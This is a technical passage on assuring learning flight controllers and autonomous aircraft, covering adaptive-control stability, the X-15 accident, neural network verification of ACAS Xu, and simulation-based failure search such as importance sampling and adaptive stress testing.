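Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A disturbance one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as long to cause instability, so a flight test could easily end before the instability appears.

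### Time delay and the delay margin

The delay margin is the longest extra delay between a command and its effect that a control loop can tolerate before its oscillations grow. For the one-gain aircraft with its gain frozen at a value k greater than a, it is

arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

with the angle in radians. Aircraft A, whose gain settled at 2.25, can tolerate 0.55 seconds. Aircraft B, at 3.60, can tolerate 0.37. A delay of 0.45 seconds would make B unstable and leave A flying, even though both had reduced their errors to almost nothing.

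Drift reduces this margin over time. Suppose the aircraft has the correct gain of 3 and the pitch-rate sensor reads 0.1 too high. The controller treats the offset as motion. With no command, the learning rule becomes k' = g·y², where y is the sensor reading, so the gain can only increase. The gain reaches about 5.9 after an hour. If the loop has a delay of 0.2 seconds, it becomes unstable when the gain passes 7.2, a little over two hours into the flight.

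In the first hour, the measured error falls from 0.05 to 0.02. An input-output test of that length would show a steadily improving controller.

Engineers can measure a learning controller's delay margin in simulation by adding an artificial delay and lengthening it, with learning switched on, until the motion diverges. They repeat this with different starting gains and commands, and report the smallest value. If the runs are too short for drift to appear, engineers should also test snapshots with gains at the edges of the permitted range. Engineers can compare the delay margin directly with the delay they measure in the aircraft's computers and actuators, which is a practical advantage over V.

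Actuator limits cause a related problem. If the elevator is at its stop, a stronger command has no effect, so the error persists and the learning rule keeps raising the gain. The gain is then too high when the elevator comes off its stop. Designers can reduce this problem by pausing the learning while an actuator is at its limit. A limit on how fast a surface can move also adds lag, which reduces the delay margin during large, rapid corrections, when the aircraft needs it most.

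### Repairs to the learning rule

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the assumptions behind the basic proofs for a common class of adaptive controllers. The designer must know the system's delay, an upper limit on its complexity, and whether a positive control input raises or lowers the output. For cases where these assumptions fail, the book distinguishes between analysing how much error the original design can tolerate and modifying the learning rule.

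One modification adds a damping term that pulls the gain back towards an approved value, k0:

k' = g·e·x − s(k − k0)

In the drifting example, with k0 = 3 and s = 0.01, the gain would stop at about 3.2. But the damping term also undoes useful learning. If damage raised a from 1 to 4, the correct gain would be 6. In calm air, the damping term would hold the gain at only 4, leaving a permanent error of 0.1 even with a perfect sensor.

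Another modification, called projection, leaves the rule unchanged while the gain is within a permitted range and stops the gain at the edge. In the drifting example, a ceiling of 6 would keep the delay margin at 0.24 seconds, just above the actual delay of 0.2 seconds. Projection is the mathematical counterpart of the range in the drone's permitted-change statement.

Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps the error bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They reran that example with a limit of 16.7 on the gain. Under the original oscillating command, the gain took about 23 minutes to reach the edge of its range and then stayed there. The system became unstable when they removed the limit.

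The designer must set the limit high enough to include the correct gain for every aircraft the controller might face, but low enough to avoid exciting the dynamics left out of the model, so the designer still needs to know something about those dynamics. Even a bounded error may be unpleasant to fly with. Under a large constant command, Hussain and colleagues' system went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away.

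L1 adaptive control addresses the conflict between learning quickly and staying robust. The controller estimates what is wrong with the aircraft very quickly, but its correction passes through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes before they reach the actuators. The speed of learning and the robustness of the loop then depend largely on different design choices. Hovakimyan, who has lectured on the method, calls this a separation between adaptation and robustness. The L1 filter acts on the control signal, whereas Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the measured output or the error did not cure the instability they studied. An L1 controller cannot correct anything that happens faster than its filter allows.

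### The X-15 accident

One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its gains automatically as the pressure of the air on the control surfaces changed. The MH-96 predated the general stability proofs for adaptive controllers of the late 1970s. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to involve loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

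In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the start of the accident to the motor of a wingtip experiment, not to the controller. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude. A minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, the motor began arcing and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control continued the mission. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams, who was probably misreading an instrument with two display modes, did not correct the drift, and the aircraft went into a spin.

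The MH-96 contributed most to the accident at the end of the flight. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the controller entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed it. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its highest gains. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. Barshi and colleagues also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

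Analysis could have helped with the oscillation. NASA (2015) reports that investigators explained it using describing functions, a method available in the 1960s. In this method, engineers replace a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a speed limit, with an equivalent gain and lag for an oscillation of a given size, then calculate whether the oscillation would sustain itself. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, doubted that designers who relied only on simulation would have found the problem.

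In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the X-15's behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed a "provably correct" adaptive design, though such a proof depends on its assumptions about the aircraft. NASA took a more cautious approach for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and a simple adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the error is excessive and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA's engineers tied this design directly to the classical stability margins.

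### Reinforcement learning that updates in flight

Newer learning controllers often have no stability proof for the complete aircraft. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports flight tests of one such controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet certified under CS-25, the European rules for large aeroplanes. The team, from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology, describes the flights as the first demonstration, on an aircraft in this class, of an automatic flight control system that does reinforcement learning in the air.

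The controller starts without a model of the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, it moves the control surfaces in a set pattern, which provides persistent excitation, and estimates a simple local model from the response. It then estimates a combined measure of future tracking error and control effort, and picks control movements that reduce it. In the continuous version, it keeps updating the model 1,000 times a second and the estimate of future error and effort 20 times a second.

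Konatala and colleagues wrote 15 requirements and checked 11. They did not check disturbance rejection in wind and turbulence, details of the response such as overshoot, tolerance of an engine failure, or handling qualities. For robustness, they used a search program to vary the simulated aircraft's balance, inertia and control effectiveness and find the combination with the worst tracking, then retuned the controller for that case. They had planned to test the flight hardware against a simulated aircraft before flying, but could not connect the aircraft model in time.

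Of the 36 flight trials listed between November 2022 and December 2023, 29 are marked as meeting the design specifications. The standard was fairly generous, since some of the successful trials had oscillatory responses. Four of the seven failures came in the first eight trials. In two of those, the controller estimated model parameters with the wrong sign, and in at least one it gave inverted commands. The basic proofs exclude this kind of error by assuming that the designer knows which way the control acts.

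The last two failures are more relevant to continued learning. In December 2023, the team changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was learning. The controller coped with lowering and raising the landing gear and with extending the flaps to 15 degrees, but both trials that took the flaps to 40 degrees during learning failed. Earlier trials that began with the flaps at 40 degrees had succeeded, with slight oscillation, so success in each configuration did not guarantee a safe transition between them.

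Konatala and colleagues also compared the controller's internal values across configurations. Tracking error changed little, while the learned control policy changed noticeably and the estimates of control effectiveness varied widely. As with aircraft A and B, the tracking results did not reveal the differences in internal state. Konatala and colleagues acknowledge that no established analytical methods exist for assessing the quality of adaptive control laws, so their evidence rests on simulation and a fairly small number of flights.

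Theorists are extending stability proofs to more complicated models. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a stability result for a broad class of noisy, nonlinear systems, provided that whatever the model leaves out stays below a threshold. When a controller models the aircraft with a neural network, a larger network may leave less out, but it can also respond more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold. The paper leaves the calculation of this trade-off to future research, so nobody can yet use its result to choose a network size for a particular aircraft.

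## Proving limits on what a trained system can output

A stability proof needs equations that describe the aircraft and the learning rule together, and engineers rarely have these for a large neural network. They can still prove a narrower property of a snapshot of the network, which is that its output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated region. They give the snapshot, the region and the limit to a program called a verifier, which searches for an input that breaks the limit (a counterexample). The verifier may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof covers every input in the region, including any that testing missed.

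Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues report in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can prove limits on a trained component's outputs if the component is fairly simple, its inputs and outputs are restricted, and both the component and those limits can be expressed mathematically. A small flight controller can meet these conditions more easily than a network that reads camera images.

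### Interval propagation

Many of the networks that engineers verify are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum, s, of its inputs and outputs max(0, s), which is the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), whose output is y = p + q. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

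Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time:

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so p and q both lie between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the bounds puts y between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of a weighted sum combines the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights.

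The result is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because p and q cannot both be positive. Interval propagation treats them as independent, so it allows p = q = 1, which no value of x can produce.

A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the region. When x is between 0 and 1, q is zero and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, p is zero and y is again at most 1. The verifier can also bound each unit with a straight line in x instead of a number. Over this region, p is at most (x + 1)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting.

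### Constraint solving

A constraint solver assumes that a counterexample exists and looks for a contradiction. Here, a counterexample would be an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1.5. Each ReLU is either active, so its output equals its input, or inactive, so its output is zero. In both cases the equations are linear and easy to solve. If x is zero or positive, y equals x, and if x is negative, y equals −x. Since y cannot exceed 1 in either case, no counterexample exists and the limit holds.

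A proof about a network with 300 ReLUs could require checking 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the cases by letting a ReLU's input and output values temporarily disagree and correcting them later.

For example, the solver might look for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5, which forces p up to 0.5. The input to p is still zero, so the solver raises that too, and x rises with it to 0.5. The input to q is now −0.5, and its output is correctly zero. The solver has found x = 0.5 without considering any cases separately.

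Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each ReLU as it runs. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost determine which network to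 use. The network scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out errors between the simulated cases. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Solving time |
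|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| For the same intruder, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all | 8 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | None given |
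| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations were acceptable. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even for a faraway intruder, so the property was wrong. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

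Solving time also depends on the size of the region. In a separate check, Katz and colleagues asked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice at five chosen points. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of an annual competition, in which thirteen verifiers took part. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, now as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The original solving times ranged from seconds to days. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

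The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its size somewhat exaggerates the progress, because some of the problems for this network let only a single pixel change. Image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to verify are a better guide to the limits. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% of those for the worst network. That network classified 85% of test images correctly, but the researchers could prove for only 60% that the classification was correct and that small changes to the pixels would not alter it.

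Verifiers are also software and can give wrong answers. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include artificial problems with known answers. A university team built the second-placed tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Before using results from any of these tools as certification evidence, a manufacturer would have to show that the tool's answers can be trusted.

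### Checking a drone that follows rules

Some drones choose their actions with written rules instead of a neural network. Engineers can check these rules with a model checker, which explores every sequence of events and decisions the program allows.

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a simple drone program against three of the UK's Rules of the Air. The rules required the drone to turn right when another aircraft approached head-on, make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and get permission before taxiing. They modelled the sensors, navigation and air traffic control only as sources of messages, which could arrive in any order. The model left out positions, aircraft dynamics and the rest of the physical world.

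The program passed. The team then introduced a typical programming mistake, so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigating. The drone would turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to follow its route, and the model checker detected the error. Checking a rule took milliseconds for a basic version of the program, but minutes or hours for one written in a richer language with explicit beliefs and goals.

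Webster, Cameron and colleagues later extended this to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, drawing some of them from interviews with experts on good piloting. One check exposed a mistake that nobody had planted. The program recorded its fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the record at only two, so it could keep an old level as well as the current one and approve a route without enough fuel. The mistake had not appeared in simulated flights because the drone always started with plenty of fuel.

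To check that the drone keeps 500 feet from other aircraft, Webster and colleagues had to add positions and speeds to the model. The rule held for a head-on encounter at every sensor range tested, with a smallest separation of 1,129 feet at the longest range. A detailed flight simulation of that encounter gave 820 feet. The simple model had assumed the drone could change heading instantly, and adding a realistic turn rate reduced its figure to 929 feet. The model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, which did not matter here but could have hidden a violation in a closer encounter.

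These programs do not learn. If a drone could rewrite its own rules, engineers would have to repeat the checks after every change, as they do for a network whose weights change.

### When the weights change

Suppose a small network on the farm drone adds a correction of y degrees to the elevator, where

y = w2·max(0, w1·x)

and x is a scaled error between 0 and 1. With w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, the correction is at most 2 degrees, comfortably inside a limit of 2.1. Then the network learns, and the weights become 2.1 and 1.05. The largest correction is now 2.205 degrees. The old proof is still correct, but it describes a network that is no longer on the aircraft.

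One answer is to repeat the proof for each new version, which suits networks that engineers retrain on the ground. At the competition's time limits, all 186 ACAS Xu problems would take at most six hours on one machine, so a team could run them overnight. The team would have to rerun them all, because retraining to fix one violation may change every weight and introduce another violation. Repeated proof is far too slow for a controller that updates many times a second. It can also stall learning, because an operator who requires a proof must keep the old version whenever the verifier times out.

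The team could instead allow only updates that preserve the property. For this network, keeping w1·w2 at or below 2.1 is enough, as long as both weights are positive. If an update would break that condition, the drone reduces w2 until the condition holds. The weights can still change a lot. For example, w1 could rise to 3 if w2 fell to 0.7.

But a deep network has no such simple condition, so the drone might need to run a verifier in flight. Changing the updates may also undermine the stability proof. The usual proofs for projection assume that the midpoint between any two permitted sets of weights is also permitted. Here the pairs (3, 0.7) and (0.7, 3) both satisfy the condition, but their midpoint, (1.85, 1.85), does not, because it allows a correction of 3.4 degrees.

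### Proving the limit for a range of weights

The remaining answer is to prove the property once, for every weight in a permitted range. If each weight can move by 0.1 in either direction, w1 lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and w2 between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval propagation works as before, with the weights as intervals too:

1. The product w1·x lies between 0 and 2.1.
2. The ReLU leaves these bounds unchanged, because neither is negative.
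3. Multiplying by w2 puts y between 0 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31.

The upper bound has risen from 2 to 2.31, which exceeds the limit of 2.1. A better verifier would not help, because the drone's output can reach 2.31 when x = 1 and both weights are at their maximum. The team has to raise the limit or narrow the range of the weights. If each weight can move by only 0.03, the bound is 1.03 × 2.03, or about 2.09, and the limit holds however the system learns, as long as its weights stay in that range.

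This is the most attractive answer for learning in flight, because the drone only has to enforce the range. It does not show that the aircraft stays stable while the weights change, so the learning rule still needs its own analysis. It also has less support from existing tools. Each problem in the 2026 competition uses a fixed network and varies only the inputs. Ladner and colleagues mention one entrant, NNV, whose latest version also handles changes in the weights.

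### Why the bounds loosen in deeper networks

Part of the growth in the output range is real, because small changes in the weights compound from layer to layer. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, where each weight can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can reach 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its value when every weight is 1. Wide layers add to this growth. If a unit sums 50 signals of size 1 and each weight can move by 0.01, the sum can move by 0.5.

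The rest comes from the method and appears even when the weights are fixed. An example is a chain of copies of the earlier network, y = p + q, in which each block receives 2y − 1 from the block before it. The true output of every block lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation treats the two units in each block as independent and carries the resulting error into the next block, so its upper bound doubles each time, from 2 after the first block to 1,024 after the tenth.

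Straight-line bounds keep this example at 1 for any number of blocks, but they also loosen on most real networks. Splitting helps when the network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. With weight ranges, the verifier may have to split the weights as well. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so halving the range of each one would create 2^13,000 cases.

A designer can avoid much of this by letting only the last layer learn. The earlier layers then stay fixed, and engineers can bound their outputs once with an ordinary verifier. If the last layer adds up ten signals between 0 and 1 and each of its weights can move by up to 0.03, the output can change by at most 0.3, however deep the network is. But the drone can then learn only new combinations of features it already computes.

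### From a network to an aircraft

Proving a property of a network's output does not prove that the aircraft is safe. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at one moment, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

Engineers can narrow this gap by including a model of the aircraft in the problem. One competition benchmark combines a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a network that approximates the quadrotor's motion, and a Lyapunov function, which is used to prove stability. The verifier must show that the system is stable throughout a region. The combined network has only 275 parameters, and the result depends on how well the approximation matches a real quadrotor.

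Cameras need a similar substitute. In a benchmark based on a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier can then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images the second network can generate, which may not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

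A proof may also fail to hold on the aircraft because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds them. The competition's organisers found that an input very close to a limit can count as a violation or not depending on how the software does the calculation. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, make it a fundamental requirement that guarantees still hold when the system moves from the development computer to the aircraft. A simple precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the aircraft needs, with a margin larger than any rounding error.

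### Joining a proof to a check of its assumptions

The hardest assumption to defend is often that conditions in service resemble those in which engineers collected their data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how likely this is and attach that probability to the proof.

One method records a system's true state alongside the state its vision network estimates. It uses these records to build a simplified model in which the system moves between a limited number of states, with a range instead of a single value for each uncertain probability. A model checker then finds the highest chance of an unsafe outcome for any probabilities within those ranges. Finally, the method uses data collected in a new environment to calculate the chance that the environment's true probabilities also lie within the ranges.

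As a simplified example, suppose a drone's camera system wrongly classifies a blocked landing pad as clear in 30 of 1,000 summer images. A 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2.0% to 4.3%. If the drone lands only after three "clear" results in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of landing on a blocked pad is at most 0.043^3, or about 8 in 100,000.

In winter, the team collects 2,000 more images of blocked pads. Suppose the team had no strong expectation about the winter error rate beforehand. If the camera gets 60 images wrong, there is a better than 99% chance that the winter error rate lies within the summer range, and the team can rely on the landing figure with about that much confidence. If the camera gets 90 wrong, the chance falls to about 30%. The summer calculation is still valid, but it probably does not apply in winter.

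The independence assumption may not hold, since glare from a low sun can spoil many images in a row. Peper and colleagues make a related assumption, because their model draws a new random disturbance from the environment at every step. They also assume that engineers know the control rule and the system's motion exactly, so that only the vision is uncertain. Their method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in a synthetic waypoint-following task and a simulation of a car climbing a hill, but these results are not evidence about aircraft.

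Peper and colleagues developed the approach for new environments, but it could also help with retraining. The model checker uses the vision network's error rates, not its weights. If a retrained network's error rates very probably fall within the old ranges, engineers could keep the existing safety calculation and repeat only the final check. They would need new images with known true answers for each version, and a network that kept learning in flight would change before they had collected enough.

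## Searching simulations for failures

Proofs become harder as networks grow and conditions become more realistic, so engineers rely heavily on simulation to test whole aircraft. The National Research Council committee expected computers to run some systems through millions of scenarios quickly, providing a statistical basis for judging their safety, but even millions of random scenarios are too few to test for rare failures.

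Suppose a drone's landing fails once in a million attempts. The standard error of a failure count is roughly its square root, so estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million simulated landings. At one second per landing, that is more than three years on one computer.

Engineers can find failures sooner by simulating conditions worse than the real ones. Importance sampling does this and still estimates how often failures would happen under real conditions. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely ways a system could fail.

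### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw disturbances, such as gusts and sensor faults, from an altered distribution that makes failures common. They then weight each result to correct for the change. If a set of disturbances x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the altered simulation, its weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

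Suppose a drone crashes on landing only if a strong gust and a GPS dropout coincide. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per landing, independently, so the crash probability is one in a million. An engineer simulates 300 landings in which the gust and the dropout each occur half the time, still independently, and about 75 end in a crash. The engineer weights each crash by its real probability divided by its simulated probability, (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.000004. The estimated crash probability is therefore 75 × 0.000004/300, which is one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Simulating landings at the real gust and dropout rates would take about 100 million runs to achieve the same precision.

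This worked because the engineer knew where to look. Suppose a frozen airspeed sensor also causes two crashes per million landings. If the altered simulation never freezes the sensor, the estimate stays at one in a million however many runs the engineer adds. If it freezes the sensor once in 10,000 runs, a set of 300 runs has a 97% chance of missing the problem. A single crash from a frozen sensor, on a landing with no gust or dropout, would raise the estimate to about 270 in a million, which is about 90 times too high. The formula is correct on average over many repeats, but any single estimate can be far off.

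Long flights make this worse, because the weight is the product of one ratio per time step. If the ratio is either 2 or ½ at each of 40 steps, the weights can range from a trillionth to a trillion, and a few runs dominate the result.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) reduce the problem by training neural networks to choose each disturbance based on the aircraft's current state. They compared their method with three others on several simulated systems. In one, an intruding aircraft changes its climb rate to hit an aircraft with a collision-avoidance system. In another, errors in the measured attitude of an F-16 disrupt its automatic recovery from a dive. Each method had 50,000 samples per trial, and the table gives the average size of its error over ten trials.

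| | Collision avoidance | F-16 recovery |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 2.2 in 100,000 | 6.6 in 100,000 |
| Random simulation | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 26% | 113% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 94% |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | 18% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the altered distribution to the worst runs, mostly generated runs in which the intruder approached from below and undersampled failures in which it approached from above. Delecki and colleagues took their true values from 10 million random runs, so these failures are much more common than those that matter most in civil aviation.

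Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, studied rarer failures. Their program finds a likely failure by reinforcement learning, generates many variations on it, and estimates the logarithm of the failure probability directly. They tested it on a drone that drifts randomly in height for five steps and fails if it drops 15 metres, because the exact failure probability is known to be 9.9 in a trillion. About 10 million runs gave an estimate of 8.6 in a trillion, with a standard error of a factor of 1.8. Random simulation would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure on average. However, the problem is far simpler than a real encounter between aircraft, because each run involves only five random numbers.

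Engineers would also like a guaranteed limit on the error after a given number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such a guarantee.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat a simulation as a series of decisions by a search program that is trying to cause a failure. For two aircraft on converging paths, it works like this:

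1. The simulator places both aircraft at a fixed starting point.
2. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn or a change in climb rate by one of the pilots. The simulator then updates the sensors, the collision-avoidance system, the pilots' responses and the aircraft.
3. The program adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to its score, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
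4. At the end, it adds a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided. Otherwise it subtracts the closest distance between them.
5. It uses the scores so far to choose disturbances for the next run.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program ranks the most likely failures it finds highest. A violent descent with a chance of one in a million scores −13.8. Five mild turns, each with a chance of one in ten, score −11.5 together, so the program ranks them above the descent if both sequences end in a near-collision. The distance penalty helps before the program has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores higher than a miss by 6,000.

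For the fifth step, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The program stores the disturbances it has tried as branches of a tree. At each branching point, it takes the branch with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of runs through that branch, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for branches with few trials. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new branch and picks random disturbances until the run ends.

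Lee and colleagues could not read the internal state of the collision-avoidance software, which came as a compiled program. They therefore let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them. An assurance team could use the same method on a component whose supplier will not share the code.

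### The ACAS X studies

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote the rules by hand. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that even a small change to those rules can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. The designers of TCAS's successor, ACAS X, instead computed its advice by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters. ACAS Xu, whose neural networks featured in the proofs above, belongs to the ACAS X family.

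Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of the airliner version of ACAS X for the FAA. They took starting points for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data, and defined a near-collision as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also ran two searches at once, feeding the same seeds to a simulator with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the program when only one system failed.

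| Search | Encounters searched | Near-collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. The aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the pilot who was now lower began to climb towards the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this weakness, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

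The 18% does not estimate the risk of collision, because the program chose the disturbances and the starting points were already dangerous. For that risk, Lee and colleagues cite random simulations, including one of nearly 6 million encounters. In that simulation, the chance of a near-collision was about 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with a later ACAS X prototype. Random simulation is therefore useful for comparing average risk. But when Lee and colleagues gave random simulation and the search the same computing time on a laptop, random simulation found no near-collisions.

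The comparison with TCAS was more informative about design. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The counts also favour ACAS X. The difference between 22 and 10 encounters is more convincing than the difference between 39 and 28 paths, because the program could return up to ten similar paths from one encounter.

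### Drone autopilots and other recent uses

*Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues, 2024) presents AITester, a tool that learns to make a drone break written rules about its flight. Testers supply a diagram of flight states, such as climb and landing, and the rules for each state. The tool gains one point for each valid command and another for each rule the drone then breaks, and loses a point for each invalid command. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it does not penalise unlikely events.

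Sartaj and colleagues trained AITester for 1,000 episodes on ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot, then compared 100 episodes of AITester with 100 of random commands. AITester recorded 34,228 violations, and random commands recorded 12,574. The AITester figure exaggerates its advantage because the tool can record one excursion many times. After removing repeats, they counted 28 violations for AITester and 19 for random commands.

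Some of these violations may be due more to how the rules were written than to the autopilot. One rule required the roll angle to stay between 0 and 5 degrees while the drone held its position, so a slight roll to the left would break it. Sartaj and colleagues did not trace the violations to faults in ArduCopter. In a second experiment, on the displays of a ground control station, AITester led them to four kinds of fault, all of which an earlier method had already found. In one case, the airspeed needle pointed to 240 knots while the readout beside it showed about 44. The researchers present the tool as an aid in early development and did not design it to produce certification evidence.

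Other researchers save time by training a faster substitute for the simulator. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a small network on data from 2,716 simulated tests to predict how close a drone would come to two obstacles. The network screened new obstacle layouts, and only the most promising went to the full simulator. On average, 42% of those tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of the random tests used for training. The predictions did not transfer well to missions with different flight paths. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, also fit a substitute model, which they use to find failures and estimate their probability.

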